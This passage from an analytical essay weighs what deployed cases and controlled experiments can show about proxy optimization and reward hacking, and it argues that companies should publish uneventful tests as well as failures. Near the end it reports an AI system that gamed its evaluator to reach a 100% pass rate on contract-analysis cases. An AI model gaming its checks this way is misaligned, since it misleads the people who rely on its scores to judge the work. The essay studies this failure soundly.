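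The survey answers should also contain realistic errors. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found the same survey model performed differently on different types of content. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* deals with the bias from who chooses to answer. The researchers could then raise the weight on predicted survey answers until the ranker began to exploit the survey model's errors. Meta gave its survey score only a modest influence, so its test doesn't show at what weight that would happen.

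### What selected cases can prove

A sceptic could reject this whole comparison because most of the known cases came to light when something went wrong, and in many of them several things changed at once. Someone who already believes that optimizing a proxy leads to harm will find examples in any such collection. Pan and colleagues did something similar when they introduced their experiments with the claim that YouTube's emphasis on watch time had harmed user satisfaction. YouTube's own account of moving away from watch time included no satisfaction figures to support this.

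The objection about uncontrolled evidence applies more to the GPT-4o rollback, which had no control group, than to the tests of love reactions, survey-trained ranking and X's feed, which all assigned users at random. Those tests can show what a change did in one product, but not how often similar changes have the same effect in other products, because companies choose which tests to publish.

Testbeds have a selection problem too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) notes that Pan and colleagues constructed their proxies by hand. Their five failures in nine attempts therefore do not estimate how often companies' proxies will fail. A researcher who designs a proxy to study hacking may choose a worse one than an engineer trying to avoid hacking, or may miss the subtle faults that get past engineers.

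A better defence of the cases is that a single well-measured example can refute a universal claim. Meta's result refutes the claim that raising satisfaction always lowers engagement, and X's experiment refutes the claim that a feed does not change its users. Such examples have less force against the experiments, because careful researchers seldom claim that something always happens. Pan and colleagues reported that more capable agents *often* did worse, which no single product can contradict. Even an apparent counterexample may fail if something else also changed, as it did with GPT-5.

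The deployed cases are more useful for revealing variables that the experiments left out. In the simulators, only the agent adapts to the proxy, but political parties said they had changed what they posted on Facebook. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of them, which changed what the count measured. Cursor's rule for discarding bad data created an incentive that was absent from the reward. One case is enough to show that each of these can happen, and researchers can then build it into a testbed and vary it.

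*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that studies of different optimization methods support "shared failure mechanisms" but not a single universal law, since they use different tasks, evaluators and measures. One of its main examples is an AI system that reached a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases by exploiting its evaluator, against 68.1% for a clean baseline. The paper treats this as a concrete failure but notes that it wasn't part of a controlled comparison. The same standard seems right for the deployed cases. Under it, one could say that version 12 and Gao and colleagues' language models probably failed for the same reason, but couldn't use Gao and colleagues' formula to predict when the next version will fail.

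Companies could reduce the selection problem by publishing uneventful tests along with the failures. A platform that runs thousands of experiments a year could release the change in the proxy and the change in a survey measure for a random sample of them. Outsiders could then estimate how often the two diverge, which they can't do from nine hand-built proxies or a dozen well-known failures.
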